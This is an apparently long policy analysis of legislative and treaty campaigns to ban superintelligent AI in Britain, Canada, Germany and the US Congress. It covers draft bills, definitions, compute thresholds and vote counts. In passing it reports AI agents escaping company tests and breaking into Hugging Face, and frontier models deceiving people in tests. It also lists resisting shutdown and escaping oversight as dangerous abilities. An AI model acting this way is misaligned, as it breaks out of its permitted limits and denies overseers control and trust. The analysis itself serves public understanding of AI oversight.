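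The May text also contains mistakes. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one that requires the minister to review documents, so a court might struggle to impose the fine. MPs or officials could easily correct this, but nobody in government had yet worked on the text.

The bill's part on international coordination probably matters most to treaty advocates. The minister "must seek to secure" a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with verification and measures to induce reluctant states to join. The minister would also have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year. An annual report would describe progress, and the first would set out the government's negotiating objectives and assess the forums where it could pursue them.

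The draft would require the government to seek a treaty but not to secure one, and British courts are reluctant to judge how ministers conduct diplomacy. The annual report would still make it awkward for a government to do nothing. The draft gives the duty to seek a treaty to the Home Secretary, although the Foreign Office normally handles treaties.

### GPT-6 Astra under the draft

In September 2026 the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, shortly before its release. If OpenAI had trained Astra in Britain with ControlAI's draft bill in force, no regulator would have had to certify whether it was a superintelligence, because the draft sets up no procedure for doing so.

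The Home Secretary would make the first decision. The minister could issue an emergency direction during Astra's training on a reasonable belief that one of its precursor skills, such as hacking, was approaching a level that threatened national security. The AI Security Institute could supply the evidence and take over some of the enforcement, which the draft lets the minister delegate to a public body. Sobel had already suggested the institute as the regulator in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

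Prosecutors could then charge OpenAI with recklessness without having to prove that Astra was a superintelligence. If they showed that the training had materially improved Astra's hacking, the court would presume that there had been a substantial risk of developing, or helping to develop, a superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that OpenAI had ignored that risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

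If prosecutors charged someone with deploying or operating a superintelligence, a jury would have to decide whether the system met the definition, probably long after its release. Test results on hacking would not settle this, because the definition requires an ability to do serious damage by overcoming the state. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July would not have settled it either, because a private company is not one of the listed authorities. A system that clearly met the definition might also be able to prevent the trial. In practice, the ban would have to rely mostly on the rules on precursors, much as MIRI's agreement relies on compute limits.

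The bill would be harder to apply to the actual Astra. If OpenAI trained it entirely abroad, the training would not be an offence in Britain, though running it in a British data centre could still be.

### The bill that Sobel introduced

MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI released the proposed law the day before Sobel was due to present it. Lawyers and journalists then often treated ControlAI's text and Sobel's bill as the same. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition almost identical to the one in the May draft, with "capability" in place of "capabilities", so ControlAI presumably revised its text slightly over the summer.

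It is safest to attribute only an outline to Sobel's bill: a ban on developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, controls on its precursors and a push for an international agreement. The prison terms and inspection powers come from the draft on ControlAI's website. Parliament's calendar lists Sobel's measure as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without "Security". An MP can introduce a bill of this kind with only a title and a summary, called the long title. Parallel Parliament notes that there may be no full text at that stage, and UK Parliament's *Housing Estates Bill*, the page for another bill of the same type, lists no papers. Reports on Sobel's bill quote either its long title or ControlAI's draft, which suggests that Parliament had not published a text of its own.

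Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law. One opponent may speak against it for the same length of time, and the House then decides whether the MP may introduce the bill. The rule appeals to MPs largely because the speech usually comes at a busy time of day. On 8 September, Sobel's speech followed Treasury questions, an urgent question about the Falkland Islands and two ministerial statements, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026).

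Sobel based his argument more on national sovereignty than on the risk of extinction. He described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. The House let him introduce the bill, which was due to have its second reading, the next stage, on 13 November.

### A refusal and a letter

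On the day of the speech, the government said it would not back the ban. It said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The next day, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the risks were international and no single country could deal with them alone, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The spokesperson said the UK would keep testing the most advanced models and base its policy on the evidence.

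That reasoning is fairly strong against a purely domestic ban, which might only move research abroad, but much weaker against a duty to seek an international agreement, which campaigners want precisely because other countries must take part. Relying on tests also has a weakness, because the AI Security Institute still had no legal power to demand access to models. The Financial Times had just reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

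The 70 or more MPs and peers who wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September were therefore knowingly asking him to change his mind. They wanted him to support Sobel's bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Stan quotes their call for "a coalition of the willing to tackle this national and international security threat", which suggests that they did not intend to wait for the United States and China. Sobel told the Guardian that he wanted Burnham to set "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created". The government did not change its position on the bill.

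Some legislators who feared the technology did not want a ban either. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the UN Secretary-General that week to ask for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". He wanted a "safety first approach" and said explicitly that he was not asking for a ban on innovation. Jones and Sobel both favoured a treaty, but they differed on whether it should allow anyone to build a superintelligence.

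### Twelfth on the list for 13 November

The Commons debates private members' bills on certain Fridays, from 9.30 am to 2.30 pm, and the first few usually take up most of the day. UK Parliament's list for 13 November had 28 bills, with Sobel's twelfth. Five of the eleven ahead of it came from one MP, the Conservative member for Christchurch, who had thirteen on the list.

At 2.30 the clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and one MP shouting "Object" is enough to block any of them. In Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025), MPs objected to one bill after another without giving a reason, and the sponsors put the bills off to later Fridays. By far the most likely outcome on 13 November is that the same happened to Sobel's bill, and it got neither a debate nor a vote. This is an inference from the bill's place on the list and the government's opposition, not from a record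 of the sitting.

An earlier slot would have been of limited help, because opponents can talk until time runs out unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. By May, only about 46 MPs had signed even ControlAI's much milder statement.

Private members' bills also have poor odds in general. In August 2025, 185 of them were still waiting for a second reading in the Commons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament*. The bills that advance tend to be those whose sponsors placed high in an annual ballot, and Sobel had not used that route. AI legislation has fared no better in the House of Lords. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a bill there in March 2025 to regulate AI more generally, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists no later stage.

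### Was the bill only a signal?

Mondaq expected the bill to make little further progress, since backbenchers often use such bills to raise awareness and put pressure on the government. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, written for PoliticsHome in July, Sobel admitted that his bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but he thought it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

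Failed bills have sometimes worked that way. In 2005 MPs from three parties presented a climate bill that Friends of the Earth had drafted for its Big Ask campaign. It did not pass, but the government later introduced its own. However, the Big Ask won over most MPs and the leader of the opposition, whereas Sobel's bill had only a fraction of that support and no party leader had adopted it.

*AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, argued that governments' growing tendency to treat AI as a security matter was more important than whether Westminster would actually ban superintelligence. It argued that this makes governments readier to accept economic costs and means companies have to deal with defence ministries and heads of government. The argument has some merit, and ControlAI's draft was written to treat AI as a security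 matter, with the Home Secretary in charge. But Burnham had given the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table before Sobel introduced his bill, so the bill may have followed the change in how the government treats AI rather than caused it. Security officials may also decide that Britain needs the most powerful systems for itself. In January Baroness Lloyd had defended Britain's AI ambitions partly by arguing that they would keep the country safe.

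On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 year (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The September letter had called for him to use the presidency to seek an agreement on superintelligence. He took up AI at the G20 but did not adopt the proposed ban. The campaign may have had some influence on his decision, though he also had the summer's AI incidents to respond to. Ministers' refusal of the shutdown power suggests that the campaign's influence was limited, since ministers responding to parliamentary pressure would probably have accepted that narrower request before the broader one.

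In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article addressed largely to Americans, Andrea Miotti promoted the bill as the first of its kind in the world. ControlAI was already working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

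## The treaty campaign in Canada and other middle powers

In early June 2026, three months before Sobel introduced his bill in London, ControlAI launched a campaign in Canada with a more demanding statement than the British one. Its supporters want the Canadian government to negotiate an international ban on developing superintelligent AI, under what ControlAI calls a "trust but verify" regime. Canada is a middle power, a state with diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China. It has eminent AI researchers but none of the leading developers, so a ban would harm its industry fairly little. That also leaves its government with little to give up in return for restraint by other countries.

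### Who signed

abramdemski, a contributor to LessWrong who talks regularly with the campaign's organiser, put the number of politicians behind the launch at 33. ControlAI's website initially showed thirteen names. One of the thirteen, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that wants independence for Quebec and won 22 seats in 2025. Another, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, had won one of those seats but signed as an independent. The 21 remaining Bloc MPs and the twelve people who signed for themselves make exactly 33, so nearly two-thirds of the support apparently came with a single signature.

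The twelve signatories were three Liberals, four Conservatives, Savard-Tremblay and four senators. The three Liberals (Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault) had all served in cabinet, but no sitting minister signed. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* names three more senators and lists Geoffrey Hinton among the expert endorsers.

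On this count, 29 of Canada's 343 MPs (about 8%) backed the statement, slightly more than the 7% of British MPs who had signed the milder text by May. A party's collective endorsement is weaker evidence of what each member thinks than individual signatures are, but no UK party had collectively endorsed ControlAI's statement.

### What "trust but verify" commits them to

Ronald Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" in nuclear arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles, which each side's inspectors could count at the other's bases. The phrase addresses the objection that rivals would cheat, but the Canadian signatories do not specify who would inspect what. They define superintelligent AI by the same three conditions as Sobel's shutdown amendment, including an ability to escape human oversight. Inspectors could not apply that definition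 to a model before someone had built it.

Canadian signatories, unlike British ones, have asked for an international prohibition with inspections, which in practice means a treaty. ControlAI usually proposes that countries pass bans at home before seeking an agreement, but the Canadian text puts the agreement first. This makes sense in a country with little frontier development to ban, but it gives legislators no bill to pass, and only the government can negotiate a treaty.

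### One lobbyist and more than 120 meetings

Samuel Buteau, who runs the Canadian campaign, previously worked on AI safety with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and that Buteau alone briefed 34 in February 2026. ControlAI (2026) reported that it had only one employee in Canada as of March.

Records of his lobbying broadly support these figures. Lobbied's *Samuel Buteau*, a third-party listing, shows 114 communications in a year. It names 27 people he contacted on eight days in February and includes entries without names for three more days. At least nine of the thirteen people first named on the statement appear in the listing between February and May, so Buteau had spoken to most of them before they signed in public.

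In Britain, nearly half of the politicians who attended a briefing later signed. If 120 Canadian politicians had attended one by the launch, the 33 supporters amount to about 28% of that number, and the individual signatures to about 10%. The request in Canada was stronger, which probably explains some of the difference. Buteau also had less time to follow up, and he seems to have avoided easier ways of getting signatures. According to abramdemski, he once made a point of persuading a politician not to conflate extinction with other worries about AI.

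### What the committees heard

ControlAI's representatives testified before two Senate committees (human rights, and transport and communications) and two House of Commons committees (ethics and industry). The group says its work "led to" a series of hearings, which also included witnesses from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. This may overstate its role, because MPs on the ethics committee adopted the motion for their AI study on 17 September 2025, when Buteau had probably only just begun. His briefings more likely influenced whom the committees invited.

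On 1 December 2025, Connor Leahy, an adviser to ControlAI, and Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder, told the House of Commons ethics committee that Canada should start negotiating a prohibition (*Evidence*, 2025). Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out. Alfour replied that any country that built superintelligence would lose control of it and so gain nothing. But he accepted that before that point "there is an actual race", in which countries benefit from stronger systems, and said this was why an agreement was necessary.

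His answer implies that rivals have a reason to stop just short of superintelligence, provided they can tell where that point is. Leahy told the same hearing that people would quite likely fail to recognise the first superintelligent system until it was too late. If both men are right, each country has an incentive to approach a limit it would probably not recognise in time, which makes a treaty more valuable but also harder to agree on.

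A Bloc member recalled that another treaty advocate, MIRI's chief executive, had told the MPs the week before that a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible. Leahy returned in April 2026 as ControlAI's US director to testify to the Senate transport and communications committee (2026).

### The government's answer

On 4 June, within days of the launch, Mark Carney's government published a national AI strategy centred on adoption. The NDP (2026), a left-wing opposition party, called it "heavy on hype" and short on guardrails. The strategy did include 50 million Canadian dollars for the country's AI Safety Institute.

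By September the government was more willing to discuss international rules. Carney proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, CityNews reported in *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Governments created the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate their regulators. Its members include the United States and China, but its standards are not legally binding. A similar board for AI could help officials agree on tests and share warnings but could not prohibit anything.

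Evan Solomon, the AI minister, did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether AI posed an existential risk. He announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to 300 million dollars in LawZero, Bengio's organisation for building safer AI. Carney also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution to oversee frontier models. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that when Solomon was asked whether Canada was leading those efforts, he pointed to domestic measures such as rules for chatbots. The government thus accepted the need for verification and common standards but did not take up the campaign's central request, a prohibition.

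### The campaign in Germany

ControlAI's German campaign was at an early stage in late April 2026, when its statement had one named supporter, the Social Democratic member of parliament Matthias David Mieves. It may have recruited more since. In the statement, ControlAI asked legislators to protect Germans from superintelligence but wrote that "Canada should negotiate" the treaty. Germany also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, but its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the country's AI alliance with Canada was largely a way to avoid depending on the United States and China.

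### Why start with countries outside the race?

One reason is that middle powers have the most to lose from a race they cannot win. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's advantage grows by itself until the leader can dominate every other country. In this account, a middle power is too far behind to compete and too weak to make the leaders stop. It can ally itself with one of them, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager", but it benefits only if its patron wins the race, keeps control of the technology, avoids a major war and then chooses to respect a weaker ally's independence.

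The paper's forecast starts with AI automating research. If progress slows before then, the forecast becomes much less certain and middle powers have less reason to take drastic action. Some people who don't share the paper's conclusions still support its wider claim that middle powers are exposed to decisions made elsewhere. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also warns of "subordination", but recommends keeping a choice of suppliers and enough bargaining power.

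### An agreement that middle powers could begin

The researchers who described Vassal's Wager then designed an agreement that could start without the United States or China, whereas MIRI's draft relies on those two powers to lead. Members would accept limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of non-members' AI services.

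If a country outside the agreement continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose penalties fixed in advance, starting with tighter export controls and escalating to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The legal basis for that claim is weak, as it is for the similar article in MIRI's draft.

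The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Approximate figures for 2025, with output at market exchange rates, show which condition is harder to meet.

| Possible members | Share of world output | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% |
| Japan, UK, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 12% | 4% |
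| India | 4% | 18% |

The first two groups would easily meet the economic condition but have less than half the required population, so they would need India or several other large developing countries. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) uses India, South Korea and Singapore as case studies of states that hedge between rival AI powers and delay choosing a side. India could complete the coalition most easily, but it has a record of avoiding this kind of commitment.

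The United States and China could join later by accepting the same limits and inspections, and would then regain access to members' markets and suppliers. The designers hope that each would also see joining as a way to isolate the other. Once one had joined, the other would be the last major holdout, facing members that made up most of the world economy.

### What it would cost the Dutch to withhold their machines

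The Dutch government probably holds the strongest instrument of any middle power, because it controls exports by ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. If it stopped all exports of these machines, chipmakers would keep producing with the ones they had but could not expand output much. They could also shift capacity from phone processors to AI chips, so phone buyers might notice the shortage before AI companies did. Withdrawing spare parts and engineers as well could have a faster effect, since the machines need constant servicing. But this would hurt Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories use the machines and whose support the coalition would want.

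ASML sold about €8 billion worth of these machines in 2024, equal to roughly 0.7% of Dutch output, and its total sales were about €28 billion. The countries in the first two rows of the table could replace even the full €28 billion each year for less than 0.1% of their combined output. The financial loss is therefore manageable if the others agree to share it.

Retaliation would be harder to compensate for. ASML makes the machines' light source in San Diego, so Washington could stop production as easily as The Hague could stop exports. The United States could also impose tariffs or question its commitment to defend the Netherlands. Beijing would lose little directly, because the Dutch have never let ASML ship one of these machines to China. A new embargo would mainly hurt American companies, and Washington would probably see it as help for China.

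A cut-off would also only buy time. MIRI notes that China is trying to replicate each step of the chip supply chain, though progress is slow, and a cut-off would give the United States a reason to do the same. Dutch leverage would be most useful as part of a wider agreement that also constrained China.

### Can a coalition change the leaders' minds?

The main objection is that none of this binds the United States or China. Critics in online discussion argued that if either country's leaders believed superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous losses to get it first. Exports make up about 11% of US output, and a total boycott by the coalition would affect only part of that, though losing essential supplies could do more damage. A government that expected superintelligence to double its economy might accept such a loss. Sanctions would be more effective on leaders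 who already doubted the benefits of superintelligence or feared losing control of it.

The critics added that the United States could pressure members one at a time. One of the designers admitted that the first version had not dealt with this, and suggested heavy penalties for leaving. He also said that the coalition's members would need to believe deeply in the danger, because those with weaker motives would be easy to pull away.

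Members might not carry out their threats. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to punish violations. That reasoning is persuasive for the United States and China but less so for Canada, which would give up little by banning superintelligence at home. A Canadian ban would therefore be weak evidence that the government would risk a trade war.

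Most of these countries also have little experience with the kind of rule the campaign wants. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that their existing prohibitions mostly concern how people use AI, not what a system can do. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for most of the exceptions.

Some critics also expect restrictions to move development elsewhere. Canada has few frontier projects to drive out, but its researchers could leave for California. MIRI accepts that even a few such moves could help a rival programme. It proposes denying chips to countries outside the agreement and forbidding members' citizens to assist them. This works if the members control most of the chips, which a coalition without the United States would not.

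Supporters reply that a coalition can change what the leaders want before it can force them to do anything. Canada led such a coalition on landmines. In October 1996 its foreign minister challenged other governments to agree on a ban within about a year, and 122 countries signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States stayed out but largely stopped using the weapons. But it later sent landmines to Ukraine, and in 2025 five European members gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. This history suggests that middle powers can create a norm without the great powers but may struggle to keep it when an outsider threatens them.

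A country that uses its supply-chain leverage to stop superintelligence gives up using it for other purposes. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises democratic middle powers to bargain with Washington for a better position, since America needs their help against China. The Dutch could not easily promise the United States a steady supply of machines in exchange for a share of the benefits while also threatening to withhold them until it stopped developing superintelligence. Forethought's plan is better if the United States can control a superintelligence and would keep its side of the bargain. If no one can control one, as ControlAI believes, a share in it would be worthless.

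## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress

Congress could order the leading American AI companies to stop, while a coalition of middle powers could only press them from abroad. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version the next day. Eleven months earlier, people in both parties had backed an open letter with the same demand.

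### The open letter of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. In 2023 the institute had asked for a six-month pause on training the largest models. The new demand had no end date and required developers to show that their work was safe. The statement's signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how governments would bind companies in other countries.

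The signatories were an unusual mix for American politics. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties, also signed, as did the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names. The best-known political figures among them were out of office, so they neither voted in Congress nor had to defend votes there.

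The institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults with the letter. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. About 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64% is a fair measure of support for the letter, because both groups in it would stop development for now. It overstates support for a permanent ban, because some of those people would allow development once there was proof. The institute was also campaigning for the policy it asked about, and the result does not show how many people would still want a halt if China carried on.

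### From the letter to a bill

ControlAI brought its individual briefings to Washington and circulated its own draft law in Congress. Sanders and Casar's bill is a separate text that relies on a compute threshold and a new government department, neither of which is in ControlAI's British draft.

Sanders had started with a bill on data centres, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March 2026. It would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. The bill cited the open letter among its reasons. Some Democrats publicly rejected the moratorium as "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*.

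After AI agents escaped from company tests that summer, Sanders turned from data centers to the technology itself. He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it three weeks later. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

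### Two definitions in three weeks

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they issued first, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to reach that level. This would have banned human-level AI as well as superintelligence. In the later release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains".

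"Most" is still a lower bar than the one in the open letter, which described systems that outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The sponsors' summaries also do not specify which humans they mean. Prosecutors could argue that a model which beats the average person at most written tasks is already illegal, while a company would compare it with the best specialist in each field. People could go to prison over this difference, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair warning. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes listed the need for a definition that survives constitutional scrutiny among the bill's main obstacles.

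A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is worded much like the one in MIRI's draft agreement and is just as hard to test.

As in the British draft, much of the bill's practical effect would therefore come from its ban on precursors. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Casar also mentioned AI that develops new AI in place of people. These abilities are easier to test for than superintelligence, but current systems already have some of them. Bengio had said in July that frontier models could already deceive people in tests. If officials counted any such result as deception,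 the ban could cover much of the AI that companies already sell. If they counted only deliberate and persistent deception, they would need a way to establish a model's intentions, and researchers do not yet have one.

### What a threshold of 10²⁵ operations catches

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which it identifies by training compute. The Standard reports that the House version sets the threshold at 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations and lets the secretary of the new department adjust it each year. Companies often keep their training compute secret, but outsiders can estimate it. For example, Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

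| Model | Estimated training compute in FLOP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Largest models of late 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 |

The threshold is ten times MIRI's ceiling, but it would still stop all the leading American companies from training a new flagship model. It would not affect universities or most small firms. With 1,000 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices, a developer would need nearly four months to reach 10²⁵ operations, even if each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second. That many operations is enough to train a model of about 167 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

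A model just below the threshold could still be very capable. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer in September 2026 could do with 10²⁵ operations what would have taken about 5 × 10²⁶ when GPT-4 was released. The secretary's annual adjustment is meant to account for such gains, but the pause would presumably start before there was a secretary to make the adjustment.

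The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Large American companies that sell in Europe therefore already have to track their training compute. A shared threshold could make it easier for negotiators to agree on a number, although crossing it in Europe leads to paperwork and safety duties, not a pause.

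Existing models would stay available, but during the pause companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not yet public. Read literally, this would also stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

### A pause that ends when a department is ready

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Unlike the open letter, these conditions do not require scientists to agree that further work is safe. Only the ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and Congress would have to pass another law to lift it.

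Congress has created a department quickly before. It established the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of the department's agencies had joined by March 2003. But those agencies brought their existing staff, whereas the AI department would have to hire scientists whom AI companies pay far more. A president who opposed the pause could nominate a secretary who would end it with permissive rules, though the Senate would vote on the appointment. Members of Congress who supported the pause could prolong it by delaying the department's funding.

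Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release. The department, advised by a board of scientists, would monitor models throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. It could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

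Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Independent individuals could face the same sentence, and other offenders a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its intellectual property and other assets, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forced dissolution and a permanent end to the company's business. American law already has a similar penalty for banks. Since 1992, regulators have been able to revoke the charter of a national bank convicted of money laundering, though they have very rarely used such powers against a large bank.

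### The instructions on international agreements

The bill would make it US policy to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue agreements that ban superintelligence. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office had already promised this international approach in its 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Casar said the aim was that "no one, anywhere, builds AI too powerful for humans to control".

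The bill would require American companies to stop as soon as it became law, even if no other country had agreed to anything. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. MIRI's draft would avoid that problem by binding the United States and China together, but companies could continue until both governments had signed.

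Unlike ControlAI's British draft, the American sponsors' summaries set no timetable for diplomacy, and they do not describe how countries would verify an agreement. But the United States has far more influence than Britain over the supply of AI chips, so its diplomats could achieve more even with briefer instructions.

Congress probably cannot force a president to negotiate. In 1989 it told the secretary of state to begin talks with other countries on protecting sea turtles from shrimp nets. Environmental groups sued because they thought the government was doing too little, and in 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress could not compel the executive to negotiate. The law's ban on shrimp imports from countries without comparable protection remained enforceable, and in 1996 governments in the Americas concluded a convention on turtles.

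The export controls may matter more to a treaty than the instruction to seek one. A president could ignore the instruction, but a law that denied American chips to any country without its own ban would give other governments a reason to negotiate. Sanders's March bill contained such a rule. The September summaries mention export controls only as one of the policies the government should pursue, which leaves the government more discretion.

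Congress could be more decisive at the end of the process. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can instead ask both chambers to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 with an interim agreement that limited American and Soviet missile launchers. That route needs fewer votes in the Senate but adds a vote in the House. Both routes require a president who supports the agreement.

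Sanders urged Trump to work with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on limits to AI, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more limited agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". He did so during Xi's visit to Washington, on the day Sanders and Casar presented their bill. Inspections that both governments had already tried under such an agreement would be useful in a later treaty, even if Khanna had no ban in mind.

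### The votes after the midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original sponsors, then asked for a pause, regulation and a ban to top the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

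Even if every Democrat agreed with her, the party would not have the votes to enact the bill against Republican opposition. The figures in the table apply if all members vote.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Fewest Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
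| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The bill will also expire if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under new numbers. Sanders's version, S. 5493, went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and Casar's, H.R. 10538, went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee in November, and Republicans control those committees until the new Congress meets.

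The incoming leaders had not made AI legislation a clear priority. Hakeem Jeffries, who expected to become speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not said whether he wanted a joint AI committee of both chambers. The party was unlikely to agree quickly on a new department and 20-year prison terms if it could not settle which committee should handle AI.

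### What the White House offered instead

Judging by his own statements, Trump would very likely veto the Act, because a ban would mean giving up a race he wants to win. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China.

His administration has put the same view into policy. In Executive Order 14409, it rejected what it called overly burdensome regulation and ruled out mandatory licences before the release of new models. Sanders and Casar's charters are such licences. According to Forkast, two administration officials hosted talks at the start of September at which all G20 members endorsed the "Carolina Principles", which advise governments against new regulators specifically for AI.

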